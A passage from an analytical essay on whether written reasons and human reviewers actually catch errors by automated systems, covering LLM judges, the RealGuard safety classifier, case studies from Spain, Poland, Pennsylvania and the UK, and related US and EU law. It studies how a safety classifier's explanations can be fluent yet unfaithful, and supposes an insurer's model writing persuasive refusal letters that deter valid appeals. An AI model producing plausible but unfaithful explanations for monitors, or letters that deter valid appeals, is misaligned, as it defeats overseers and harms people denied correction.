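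None of the six judges showed a consistent preference by gender, with shifts between −6 and 4 points. A clinic therefore can't assume that its judge responds to every label or that it ignores them all, and reading the rationales won't show which labels affect it. The simplest protection is to remove dates and authors' details before the judge sees the text. If a detail has to stay, the clinic can run the judge again with that detail changed. Zheng and colleagues similarly control for the order of answers by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the verdicts match.

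### Scoring a safety classifier's explanations

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that writes its rationales only when an auditor asks for them. For each conversation with a chatbot, RealGuard decides whether the user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused, and whether its response is harmful. An earlier classifier, GuardReasoner, writes out its reasoning first, and its largest version takes 792 milliseconds per conversation. RealGuard reasons in latent states, which are lists of numbers inside the model, and its version of the same size takes 57 milliseconds.

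Auditors can't interpret RealGuard's latent states, which are just numbers, so a second, smaller model uses them and the conversation to write an explanation on request. This model was trained on shortened versions of the rationales in GuardReasoner's training data. That training did not directly check whether an explanation matched what had driven RealGuard's decision.

Liu and colleagues report a failure in which a user asks whether digoxin, a heart drug, is fatal (misspelling it "digoxen"), and the chatbot answers that it is not. An overdose of digoxin can kill, but RealGuard labels the response unharmful and explains that it gives factual information without negative implications. A pharmacist would reject this judgment immediately, but a content moderator with no medical training might accept it, because the response is calm and on topic and the explanation describes it as factual.

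Liu and colleagues score the explanations with another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, in two ways:

- *Label recovery*: the scorer reads the conversation and the explanation, and predicts the correct label mainly from the explanation. The researchers compare its prediction with the dataset's label.
- *Acceptability*: the scorer decides whether the explanation broadly fits the conversation and gives enough support for a judgement. An explanation can be brief or incomplete and still pass.

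The largest version of RealGuard scores 83.86% on label recovery (an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) and 87.73% on acceptability. The researchers' "audit utility score" is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 83.86 × 87.73 ÷ (83.86 + 87.73), or 85.75.

That name may mislead an auditor. The scorer has access to the conversation, so it may recover the right label with little help from the explanation. Label recovery also penalises accurate explanations of mistakes. If RealGuard wrongly labels a response unharmful and the explanation accurately gives the reason, the scorer may predict "unharmful" and the explanation loses credit, even though an auditor needs exactly this kind of explanation.

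The acceptability prompt does not include the correct label, so a scorer without information about digoxin could accept the explanation in the example. Qwen3.5-27B also shortened the rationales used to train the explaining model, so it may be biased towards explanations that resemble its own selections. Its instructions were to copy original sentences where possible, which limits this risk.

When the explaining model was given only the conversation, the scorer still accepted 83.75% of its explanations, only four points fewer than when it also had RealGuard's latent states. A model can therefore get most of the acceptability score without any information about how RealGuard reached its decision. Mayne and colleagues found something similar when they replaced models' explanations with those of other models. The latent states seem to add something, but the score mainly measures how plausible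 the explanations are.

People checked 386 of the explanations and agreed with the scorer on acceptability 94.8% of the time. If both had accepted 88% of explanations at random, they would have agreed about 79% of the time. The difference is decent evidence that the scorer applies the criteria much as people do and can replace a person on this task. It doesn't resolve the other objections, because the people used the same criteria. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations may not be faithful and that fluent ones can support wrong decisions.

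### A worked audit

The clinic could audit its judge with 800 recent drafts chosen at random. A dietitian first reads each draft without the verdict or the rationale, and passes or fails it. Separately, a panel of other dietitians decides whether the draft should pass, also without seeing the judge's output. The panel needs several members because specialists in the study by Szymanski and colleagues often disagreed. The clinic should count drafts the panel cannot agree on separately, because no override of them is clearly right or wrong.

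The first dietitian then reviews the drafts again. For a random half, she sees only the judge's verdict, and for the other half she also sees the rationale. Without the verdict-only half, the clinic could not separate the effect of the rationale from the effect of the verdict or of a second review.

Suppose that the judge is right on 340 of the 400 drafts in each half and wrong on 60, and that the dietitian's blind answers are equally good in both halves. The figures below are invented. In the first row, an override is a blind answer that differs from the judge's verdict.

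| What the dietitian sees | Overrides | Right overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Share of judge's 60 errors caught | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 82 | 48 | 59% | 80% | 88.5% |
| Draft and verdict | 58 | 40 | 69% | 67% | 90.5% |
| Draft, verdict and rationale | 36 | 26 | 72% | 43% | 89.0% |

With the rationale, the dietitian makes eight fewer wrong overrides than with the verdict alone, but she also catches fourteen fewer of the judge's errors (26 instead of 40). If the clinic looked only at the share of overrides that were right, it would miss this loss and conclude that rationales help. Assuming that she never overrides a verdict she first agreed with, her relative self-reliance falls from 83% with the verdict alone to 54% with the rationale, while her relative AI reliance rises from 47% to 71%.

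Whether that trade-off is bad depends on the type of error. A wrong pass might send a patient with kidney disease a recommendation to eat more potassium, while a wrong fail only sends a sound reply back for redrafting, so the clinic should count the two separately. If the judge fails very few drafts, the clinic should also sample extra failed ones and weight the results to match the usual proportions of passed and failed drafts.

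With 60 errors in each half, the 23-point gap in errors caught has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 41 points. With a quarter as many drafts, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The 1.5-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance even in the full sample.

The dietitian will probably override more often in the audit than in her normal work, where she sees the verdict before forming a view. The clinic can estimate the difference by slipping some audit drafts, with their verdicts and rationales, into the ordinary queue of a colleague who hasn't seen them.

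The clinic can also rerun the judge on the same 800 drafts with the source or date changed, without taking more of the dietitian's time. If the overrides or reruns show a pattern, such as a tendency to pass long replies, the dietitian can rewrite the criteria. She should then test the new criteria on drafts outside this set, because criteria written to fix mistakes on these drafts will work better on them than on later ones.

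## How often reviewers override deployed systems

The dietitian's audit works because the clinic records her own answers and a panel separately decides which drafts are good. An organisation that has never run such an audit may still know its *override rate*, the share of automated decisions that its reviewers replace. This rate is easy to collect but much less informative than it seems.

If a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers override 30, they correct at most 30 errors and leave at least 70. In general, the share of errors that reviewers correct is at most the override rate divided by the error rate, here 3% ÷ 10%, or 30%. They reach that limit only if every override is right, and each wrong override adds an error. The table shows four situations with the same 3% override rate.

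| Wrong decisions before review | Right overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 of 30 | 70 |
| 100 | 15 of 30 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 of 30 | 124 |

In the first row, attentive reviewers are checking an accurate system. In the last row, reviewers do no better than picking 30 cases at random. An organisation that knows only the override rate can't tell which row describes its situation. High rates are ambiguous too. If reviewers override 30% of decisions and the system errs in only 10%, at least two-thirds of their overrides are wrong.

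### Risk ratings in Spain

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence against women who have reported violence by a partner. An officer answers questions about the case, such as whether the man has shown controlling behaviour, and the software returns a risk level. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers can raise the level by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* also gives a figure of 95%, but both figures may come from the same study, so the second doesn't necessarily confirm the first.

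Officers see a risk level but no written rationale. The psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that the algorithm gives more weight to items that research has linked to repeat violence, but declined to disclose the formula.

If VioGén rates the risk too low in 10% of cases, officers who change 5% of ratings can correct at most half of those errors. That limit is worrying, but accepting the other 95% of ratings doesn't show that officers are careless. Officers enter the answers that the ratings are based on, so they might often have reached the same rating without the software.

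Deferring to an automated rating can have terrible consequences. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The same article credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall. One death cannot show how many ratings are wrong, because even when the ratings are accurate, some women rated as low risk will be attacked again by their partners. But it does show why a count of overrides is a poor measure of safety, because a missed override that led to a death counts the same as one that would only have added a routine check.

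Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, an algorithm that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. Euronews (2024) reports that it scores each prisoner on 43 risk factors and its conclusions go into the report a judge typically receives when a prisoner applies for parole. Staff may disagree with the algorithm, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* finds that their evaluations seem to match it in the great majority of cases. That description is too vague to put a limit on how many of the algorithm's errors staff correct.

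Critics and supporters of RisCanvi read this agreement differently. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study that discusses both Spanish systems, concludes that human oversight is ineffective in practice. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, writes that the system is about as accurate as human experts, tends to be more lenient than they are, and helps make decisions consistent. If he is right, some of the agreement may reflect sound ratings, but the agreement alone does not establish either view.

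Errors are also hard to identify when a system makes forecasts. Eticas' *RisCanvi* cites a study of 410 prisoners on temporary release, in which 42.7% of those rated at medium or high risk of a violent offence did not reoffend. Those ratings were not necessarily wrong, because a prisoner with a 60% chance of reoffending still has a 40% chance of not doing so. The limit of override rate divided by error rate therefore works for a benefits refusal that breaks a rule, but not for a forecast, whose accuracy can be measured only across a whole group.

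Override rates also exclude people who had no rating to override. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had not yet assessed them or because their assessment had expired after six months.

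### Job centres in Poland

Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help.

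A counsellor interviewed each person and chose from fixed answers, 22 of them for the question about the main obstacle to returning to work. The algorithm turned the answers into a profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer choices from interviewees, as a precaution against abuse. Because counsellors chose the answers, they knew what had gone into the decision, unlike many reviewers, but the algorithm gave them only a category, without reasons for it.

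HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile, so a low override rate would be weak evidence that counsellors trusted the algorithm. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. A written rationale might have helped counsellors argue for a different profile without making it easier to assign one.

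Counsellors could also have influenced the result without overriding anything. If someone describes both a bad back and a lack of local jobs, the counsellor has to record just one answer, and a counsellor who knows how the scoring works can choose the one that leads to the profile she prefers. A police officer filling in VioGén's questions could do the same. The official record would then show that the counsellor or officer agreed with the system, even though they had steered its result. An organisation could check for this by comparing a sample of answers with notes or recordings of the interviews.

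### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The best field evidence that reviewers can reject a wrong output comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 reports in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

From August 2016, the workers saw a score from 1 to 20 that a model calculated from administrative records. The tool did not explain the score or show any of the data behind it. If the model gave a child a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

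A technical fault then made database queries wrongly return zeros, which corrupted some of the scores. The model might, for example, have treated a family with a long history as having none. Most scores were still right or nearly so. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

| What the worker saw | Sent for investigation |
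|---|---|
| Mandatory flag, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag that should not have appeared | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other scores of 11–15 | About 30% |

Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of the wrong ones, so they were clearly not following the tool blindly. The difference between the two rates is modest, though, and more than half of the wrong flags still led to an investigation. If a third of the flags were wrong, then of the 34 overrides per 100 flags, about 14 were of wrong flags and 20 were of right ones. But overriding a right flag is not necessarily a mistake, because the score covers only part of what matters, and the call may show that an investigation is unnecessary.

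Workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports scored 11 to 15, they investigated those with underestimated scores about twice as often as the others. After those investigations, the county opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores and 15% of the rest. This supports the workers' choices independently of the model's score, although nobody knows what investigations would have found in the reports they screened out. Below the highest scores, there was no comparable pattern when the score was too high.

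The workers could correct the score without a rationale because they had heard or read the original report and could still open the administrative records, which held the right history even when the model had received zeros. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. A worker who finds four earlier reports in a family's file can decide to investigate without realising that the score is wrong, and she might have made the same decision with no score.

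The result is encouraging for case review but is weak evidence that people can audit a model. Finding the fault would have required comparing the model's inputs with the records, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did afterwards.

They think an explanation could have either helped or hindered workers. If the tool had displayed its inputs, a worker might have seen "no earlier reports" beside a file with four and reported the error. Or she might have trusted the summary and never opened the file. The study cannot show which would have happened, but the second possibility fits the experiment in which written explanations drew participants' attention away from the shift plan they were judging.

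Part of the workers' apparent skill at catching errors could come from how the researchers recalculated the scores. Records change as a case develops, including who is listed as the perpetrator. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the original score would look too low, and the worker would seem to have caught an error that wasn't there when she decided. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that these later changes affected scores less than the false zeros did.

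The tool did influence the workers. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that a correct score would have flagged as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The score and the need for a supervisor's approval were introduced together, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the score itself and how much from the approval step.

Even a useful override rate can hide unequal treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues themselves found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the mandatory policy worsened racial disparities. An organisation that publishes its override rate should therefore break it down by group, and by whether the override helped or harmed the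 person concerned.

### What it costs to disagree

The Allegheny workers needed permission for some overrides, and UK immigration caseworkers have to explain theirs in writing. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) applies fixed rules to immigration records. A decision by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office as saying that each rule includes or excludes certain conditions to recommend the next action a caseworker could consider. The Home Office says the tool is meant to save staff time searching for their next case.

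The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about IPIC. Its report *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials have good reason to accept recommendations without much thought because they have targets to meet and a backlog to clear.

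That incentive could be strong. Suppose a caseworker needs six minutes to accept a recommendation and twenty to reject it, because she has to write up her reasons. Rejecting four in a day takes her an extra 56 minutes, in which she could have accepted nine more. If her manager counts completed cases, four careful rejections make her look slow. A rationale that reveals a mistake saves her some checking, but rejecting the recommendation still takes most of the extra time.

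This is a reason to suspect rubber-stamping, but it doesn't show how often it happens. Neither of Privacy International's accounts of IPIC gives a rejection rate, and the group openly opposes the policies that the tool serves. The Allegheny workers also faced a barrier to disagreement, but they overrode a third of the mandatory flags.

It is reasonable to ask caseworkers to explain an override, because the explanation gives managers a record they can learn from and may stop a reviewer from overriding on a hunch. But caseworkers don't have to explain why they accept a recommendation. The Home Office could require the same explanation for a random sample of acceptances. This would remind caseworkers that accepting is also a decision, and managers could see whether caseworkers had looked at anything besides the recommendation.

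Accountability can make reviewers more or less willing to override a system. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which being answerable to others reduced automation bias, while complex tasks and time pressure increased overreliance. But a reviewer who must answer only for her overrides is safer following the system, like a judge who accepts a jail recommendation to avoid blame. If the reviewer's employer investigates every bad outcome after an override and none after an acceptance, telling her to use her own judgement will achieve little.

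Some forms leave reviewers no room for judgement on part of a tool's output. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) describes a second Home Office tool, used in quarterly reviews of migrants who wear GPS ankle tags. Reviewers can accept or reject its recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag or replace it with a device the person carries. The tool also generates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time before someone can move off the ankle tag. Privacy International argues that this score amounts to a decision without meaningful human involvement. An override rate for the recommendations would not cover the score.

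Reviewers also need a source of information that does not share the system's mistakes. In Allegheny County, the file was right when the score was wrong, but in the UK the record itself may be wrong. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which immigration records listed people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. If IPIC recommends removing someone from the country because the database wrongly shows that their visa has expired, a caseworker who checks the database will see the same wrong date, and a rationale citing that date would not reveal the error. To catch it, she would need to see the visa itself or talk to the person who holds it.

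### What appeals can add

The people affected by a decision often have such evidence and can present it in an appeal, but only if they know there is something to appeal against. Eticas found that only 35% of women knew their VioGén risk score. Privacy International reports that the Home Office gave people no information about how it used IPIC in decisions about them. In Poland, the digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people, and called for a right to appeal against the assigned profile. A lack of successful appeals in any of these systems would be poor evidence that the decisions were right.

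When people receive a decision with reasons, appeal figures need to be read as carefully as override rates. Suppose a health insurer uses a language model to refuse treatment requests and write the refusal letters. Of 10,000 patients it refuses, 100 appeal and 80 win. Critics could cite the 80% of appeals that succeeded, while the insurer could cite the 0.8% of refusals it had to reverse. Both figures are correct, but neither is the error rate, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal and patients who are very ill may be less likely to.

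The refusal letters could also change the reversal rate. Suppose the insurer adopts a model that writes more persuasive letters, and half of the patients who would have won are convinced and don't appeal. Appeals fall from 100 to 60 and successful appeals from 80 to 40, so the reversal rate falls from 80% to 67%. The refusals are as accurate as before, but 40 more patients go without treatment that the insurer should have covered.

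To find out how often its refusals are wrong, the insurer would have to examine those that nobody appealed. If doctors who had not seen the letters reviewed a random sample of 200 and found 20 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%. That rate would mean about 990 wrong decisions among the 9,900 refusals nobody appealed, about twelve times as many as the appeals had corrected.

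## Laws that depend on reviewable reasons

An insurer that samples its own refusals does so by choice, but several laws require anyone using an automated system to provide a written reason for its decisions or ensure that a professional can review one. These laws differ in who receives the reason and in whether it must be faithful to how the system decided, understandable to the reader, or specific enough for the reader to check.

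### Decision-support software in American medicine

In the United States, medical software can escape regulation as a device partly because a professional can review the reasons for its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require a review before sale. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list four criteria that the software must meet:

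- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

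The radiologist's pneumonia software fails the first criterion because it analyses an X-ray. It remains a device however good its written reasons are.

The current guidance on these criteria is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version in January. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling disclose:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
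- the information it needs, how to obtain it and what quality it must have
- in plain language, how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies
- the relevant facts about the patient in question, and anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the input

Developers may use another approach if it also allows independent review, but complexity and commercial secrecy do not excuse them from giving an adequate account.

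One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It names the practice guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's details match the criteria for treatment, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the medical record. A kidney specialist can check each of these against the patient's chart, much as the caseworker compared the refusal with a payslip. The criterion therefore mainly requires a reason that the specialist can check. The list of inputs is especially useful because it helps her work out whether she has information that the software lacks.

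The FDA also thinks it helps if the professional can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, which comes closer to faithfulness. If a program works by matching patients to guidelines, the match it displays is the logic it used. A language model could display the same match after reaching its recommendation some other way, and the recommended disclosures do not include a test for this.

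Under the January revision, software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment still fails the third criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The revision also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. The new policy can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events, but not software that predicts them for the next 24 hours, because the physician is unlikely to have time to review its basis. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

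Radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses followed wrong first choices more often than those who saw one, so allowing a single recommendation is not obviously more dangerous than requiring a list. The condition that only one option be suitable is harder to defend. The physician is supposed to check whether a patient has only one suitable antibiotic, and software that recommends the wrong drug may also be wrong that there is no alternative.

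A bigger weakness is that the fourth criterion concerns what the software is *intended* to do. A developer can satisfy it without showing that physicians who read the reasons catch wrong recommendations. The FDA recognises automation bias and excludes urgent decisions because of it, but says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Radiologists with no time limit still followed wrong diagnoses, so lack of time is not the only cause. Exempt software may also be sold without a regulator first checking it for errors that physicians could miss.

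### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

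These provisions require output that the overseer can understand. They do not require a written rationale, so a probability with clear instructions might be enough. They also do not require evidence that overseers override the right decisions. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI still reasoned worse after reading faulty advice. The authority to override may help more in places like the Polish job centres, where the rules made it difficult to change a profile.

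Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each reviewer independently misses 40% of false matches, both miss only 16%. But if the same convincing output misleads both, they could both miss close to 40%. The value of a second reviewer therefore depends on whether she has other evidence to look at.

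Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The reason given must be understandable, and an honest account of the system's role would have to be faithful, at least in outline, to how the decision was made. A bank could not truthfully say that a loan officer had made up her own mind if she had accepted the system's answer in seconds. The article does not explicitly require an explanation detailed enough for the applicant to test.

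The right to an explanation in Article 86, as adopted in 2024, covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act, among them credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and emergency triage. Diagnostic software that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device falls under a different part of the Act. The radiologist would therefore have Article 14's protections as an overseer, but her patient would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the pneumonia diagnosis. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) is too broad in arguing that the Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven recommendations.

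Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

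It is less clear when Article 86 applies, because it is in a different chapter of the Act, on monitoring and market surveillance, whose start date was also 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. Applicants probably cannot make much use of it before December 2027.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

Europeans already have a right to information about some automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this right includes. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the assessment, how it had reached its result. According to the Austrian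 court that referred the case, the information the firm gave her indicated that her creditworthiness was good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

The EU Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The firm had to give her a concise and intelligible explanation that would help her contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either.

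This is the most demanding legal standard described here. The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, "intelligible" requires one she can understand, and the link to contesting the decision requires one she can check. Ankolekar writes that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies what a meaningful explanation requires. After this ruling, that was no longer quite true of the GDPR, although the Court did not say what a meaningful explanation would look like in a clinic.

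The Court suggested that a firm might meet the standard by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, Dun & Bradstreet might say that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. A regulator with only black-box access could test this claim by resubmitting the customer's data with one fewer unpaid bill. The claim would accurately describe the system's behaviour without revealing its internal workings.

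But the firm would still choose which changes to mention. Suppose the bank in the earlier loan example tells the refused woman that another £3,000 of income would have led to approval. That may be true and provable, but the model may also have approved her if she were a man, and the bank leaves this out.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. An authority that receives both the firm's method and its explanation can check whether the explanation is faithful to the method, which neither the applicant nor a loan officer can do. But this check starts only after someone complains,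 and it is slow. This case spent almost three years at the EU Court alone.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that keeping a clinician in charge, which is meant to protect patients, may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. A 2023 ruling by the same court, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), limits this problem for credit scores. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender whose staff almost never depart from the score may therefore struggle to argue that their involvement takes the case outside the rule.

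### Notices to refused borrowers in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant an *adverse-action notice* that states the specific principal reasons or tells her that she can request them. The notice goes to the applicant, so it does not help a loan officer review the decision before the bank issues it.

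The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to describe the factors it actually considered and to include every principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car counted against her, the notice must say so, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, so a notice can be faithful and still give her only a limited understanding of the decision.

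For a scoring system that adds up points, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. In the invented example below, the applicant has 117 points and needs 138 to pass.

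| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 12 | 25 (13 short) | 20 (8 short) |
| Missed payments | 20 | 30 (10 short) | 32 (12 short) |
| Income | 45 | 48 (3 short) | 55 (10 short) |
| Existing debts | 40 | 37 (3 above) | 38 (2 above) |

If the notice gives two reasons, the first method produces time in the job and missed payments, and the second produces missed payments and income. Both notices describe the same calculation accurately, so even a simple, fully known formula may not have a single correct set of main reasons. A language model has no such table of points, so the lender has to estimate what drove the decision, and an error in the estimate will make the notice unfaithful.

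The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, addressed this problem in two circulars. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains that lenders had to give precise reasons even when their models were too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB warned that explanations produced after the decision only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from the bureau's sample forms unless those reasons accurately described why they had refused the applicant.

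The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), and the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both. The bureau gave general grounds, including a policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. It did not specifically reject either circular's reading of the law, and it said it might restore some of the documents.

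The duty to give specific reasons remains in force because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 makes three main changes to the regulation, none of which concerns the notices that give these reasons. But lenders no longer have the clearest official statement that they must validate an explanation of a complex model, and the bureau has said it is reducing its enforcement.

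One of the three changes does affect audits. The new rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. If a bank's model penalises short employment and therefore refuses more women than men, each notice can state the reason accurately, but no single notice will show the pattern. The bank now has less legal reason under Regulation B to look for it. Refusing a woman because of her sex remains unlawful, but she would not learn of it from a notice based on an unfaithful rationale.

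### Ben Green's objection and the case for reasons

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies by the legal and policy scholar Ben Green, argues that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies require. An agency can nevertheless point to its reviewers to justify using a flawed algorithm, and when the algorithm causes harm, the blame may fall on a caseworker rather than on the officials who bought it or the company that sold it.

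Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal, and the agency would need democratic approval. The demand for evidence distinguishes Green's proposal from Article 14, which requires a design that makes oversight possible.

The evidence on reviewers supports a narrower version of Green's claim. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County corrected many scores that were too low, and online workers caught errors in mazes when the AI's route made them visible. People can sometimes oversee a system, but a law cannot assume they will whenever it gives them a written reason and permission to disagree. Green's demand for evidence is therefore stronger than his general pessimism, because oversight has to be tested for each task.

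Defenders of reason-giving laws can reply that reasons also help people other than the reviewer. A tenant who reads that her income was £2,300 can point out that this included back pay, even if the caseworker missed it. A written reason commits the organisation to a claim that others can test later. If a bank says it refused an applicant because she had been in her job for only two years, a regulator can ask why it approved 300 people with similar finances who had less time in theirs. Reasons can be used in both ways even when the first reviewer approved the decision without thinking.

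This reply is a good justification for adverse-action notices, Article 86 and the right in the Austrian case. It does not answer Green's point about reviewers, since a right of appeal is no evidence that the caseworker would have stopped the error. The reply also depends on the kind of reason people receive. A persuasive but unfaithful letter can discourage a justified appeal, and a vague one gives the applicant nothing to refute.

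The reply is weakest for the FDA's exemption. The criterion concerns reasons given to the professional and doesn't entitle the patient to see them. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients counts as a device, so the exemption applies only when the recommendations go to a professional. If the physician accepts a wrong recommendation, the patient may never learn that software was involved, let alone see a reason to dispute. Green's demand for evidence therefore matters most here. A developer could meet it by testing physicians on cases that include wrong recommendations, showing them the same reasons they would see in practice, and reporting how many of the errors the physicians caught.
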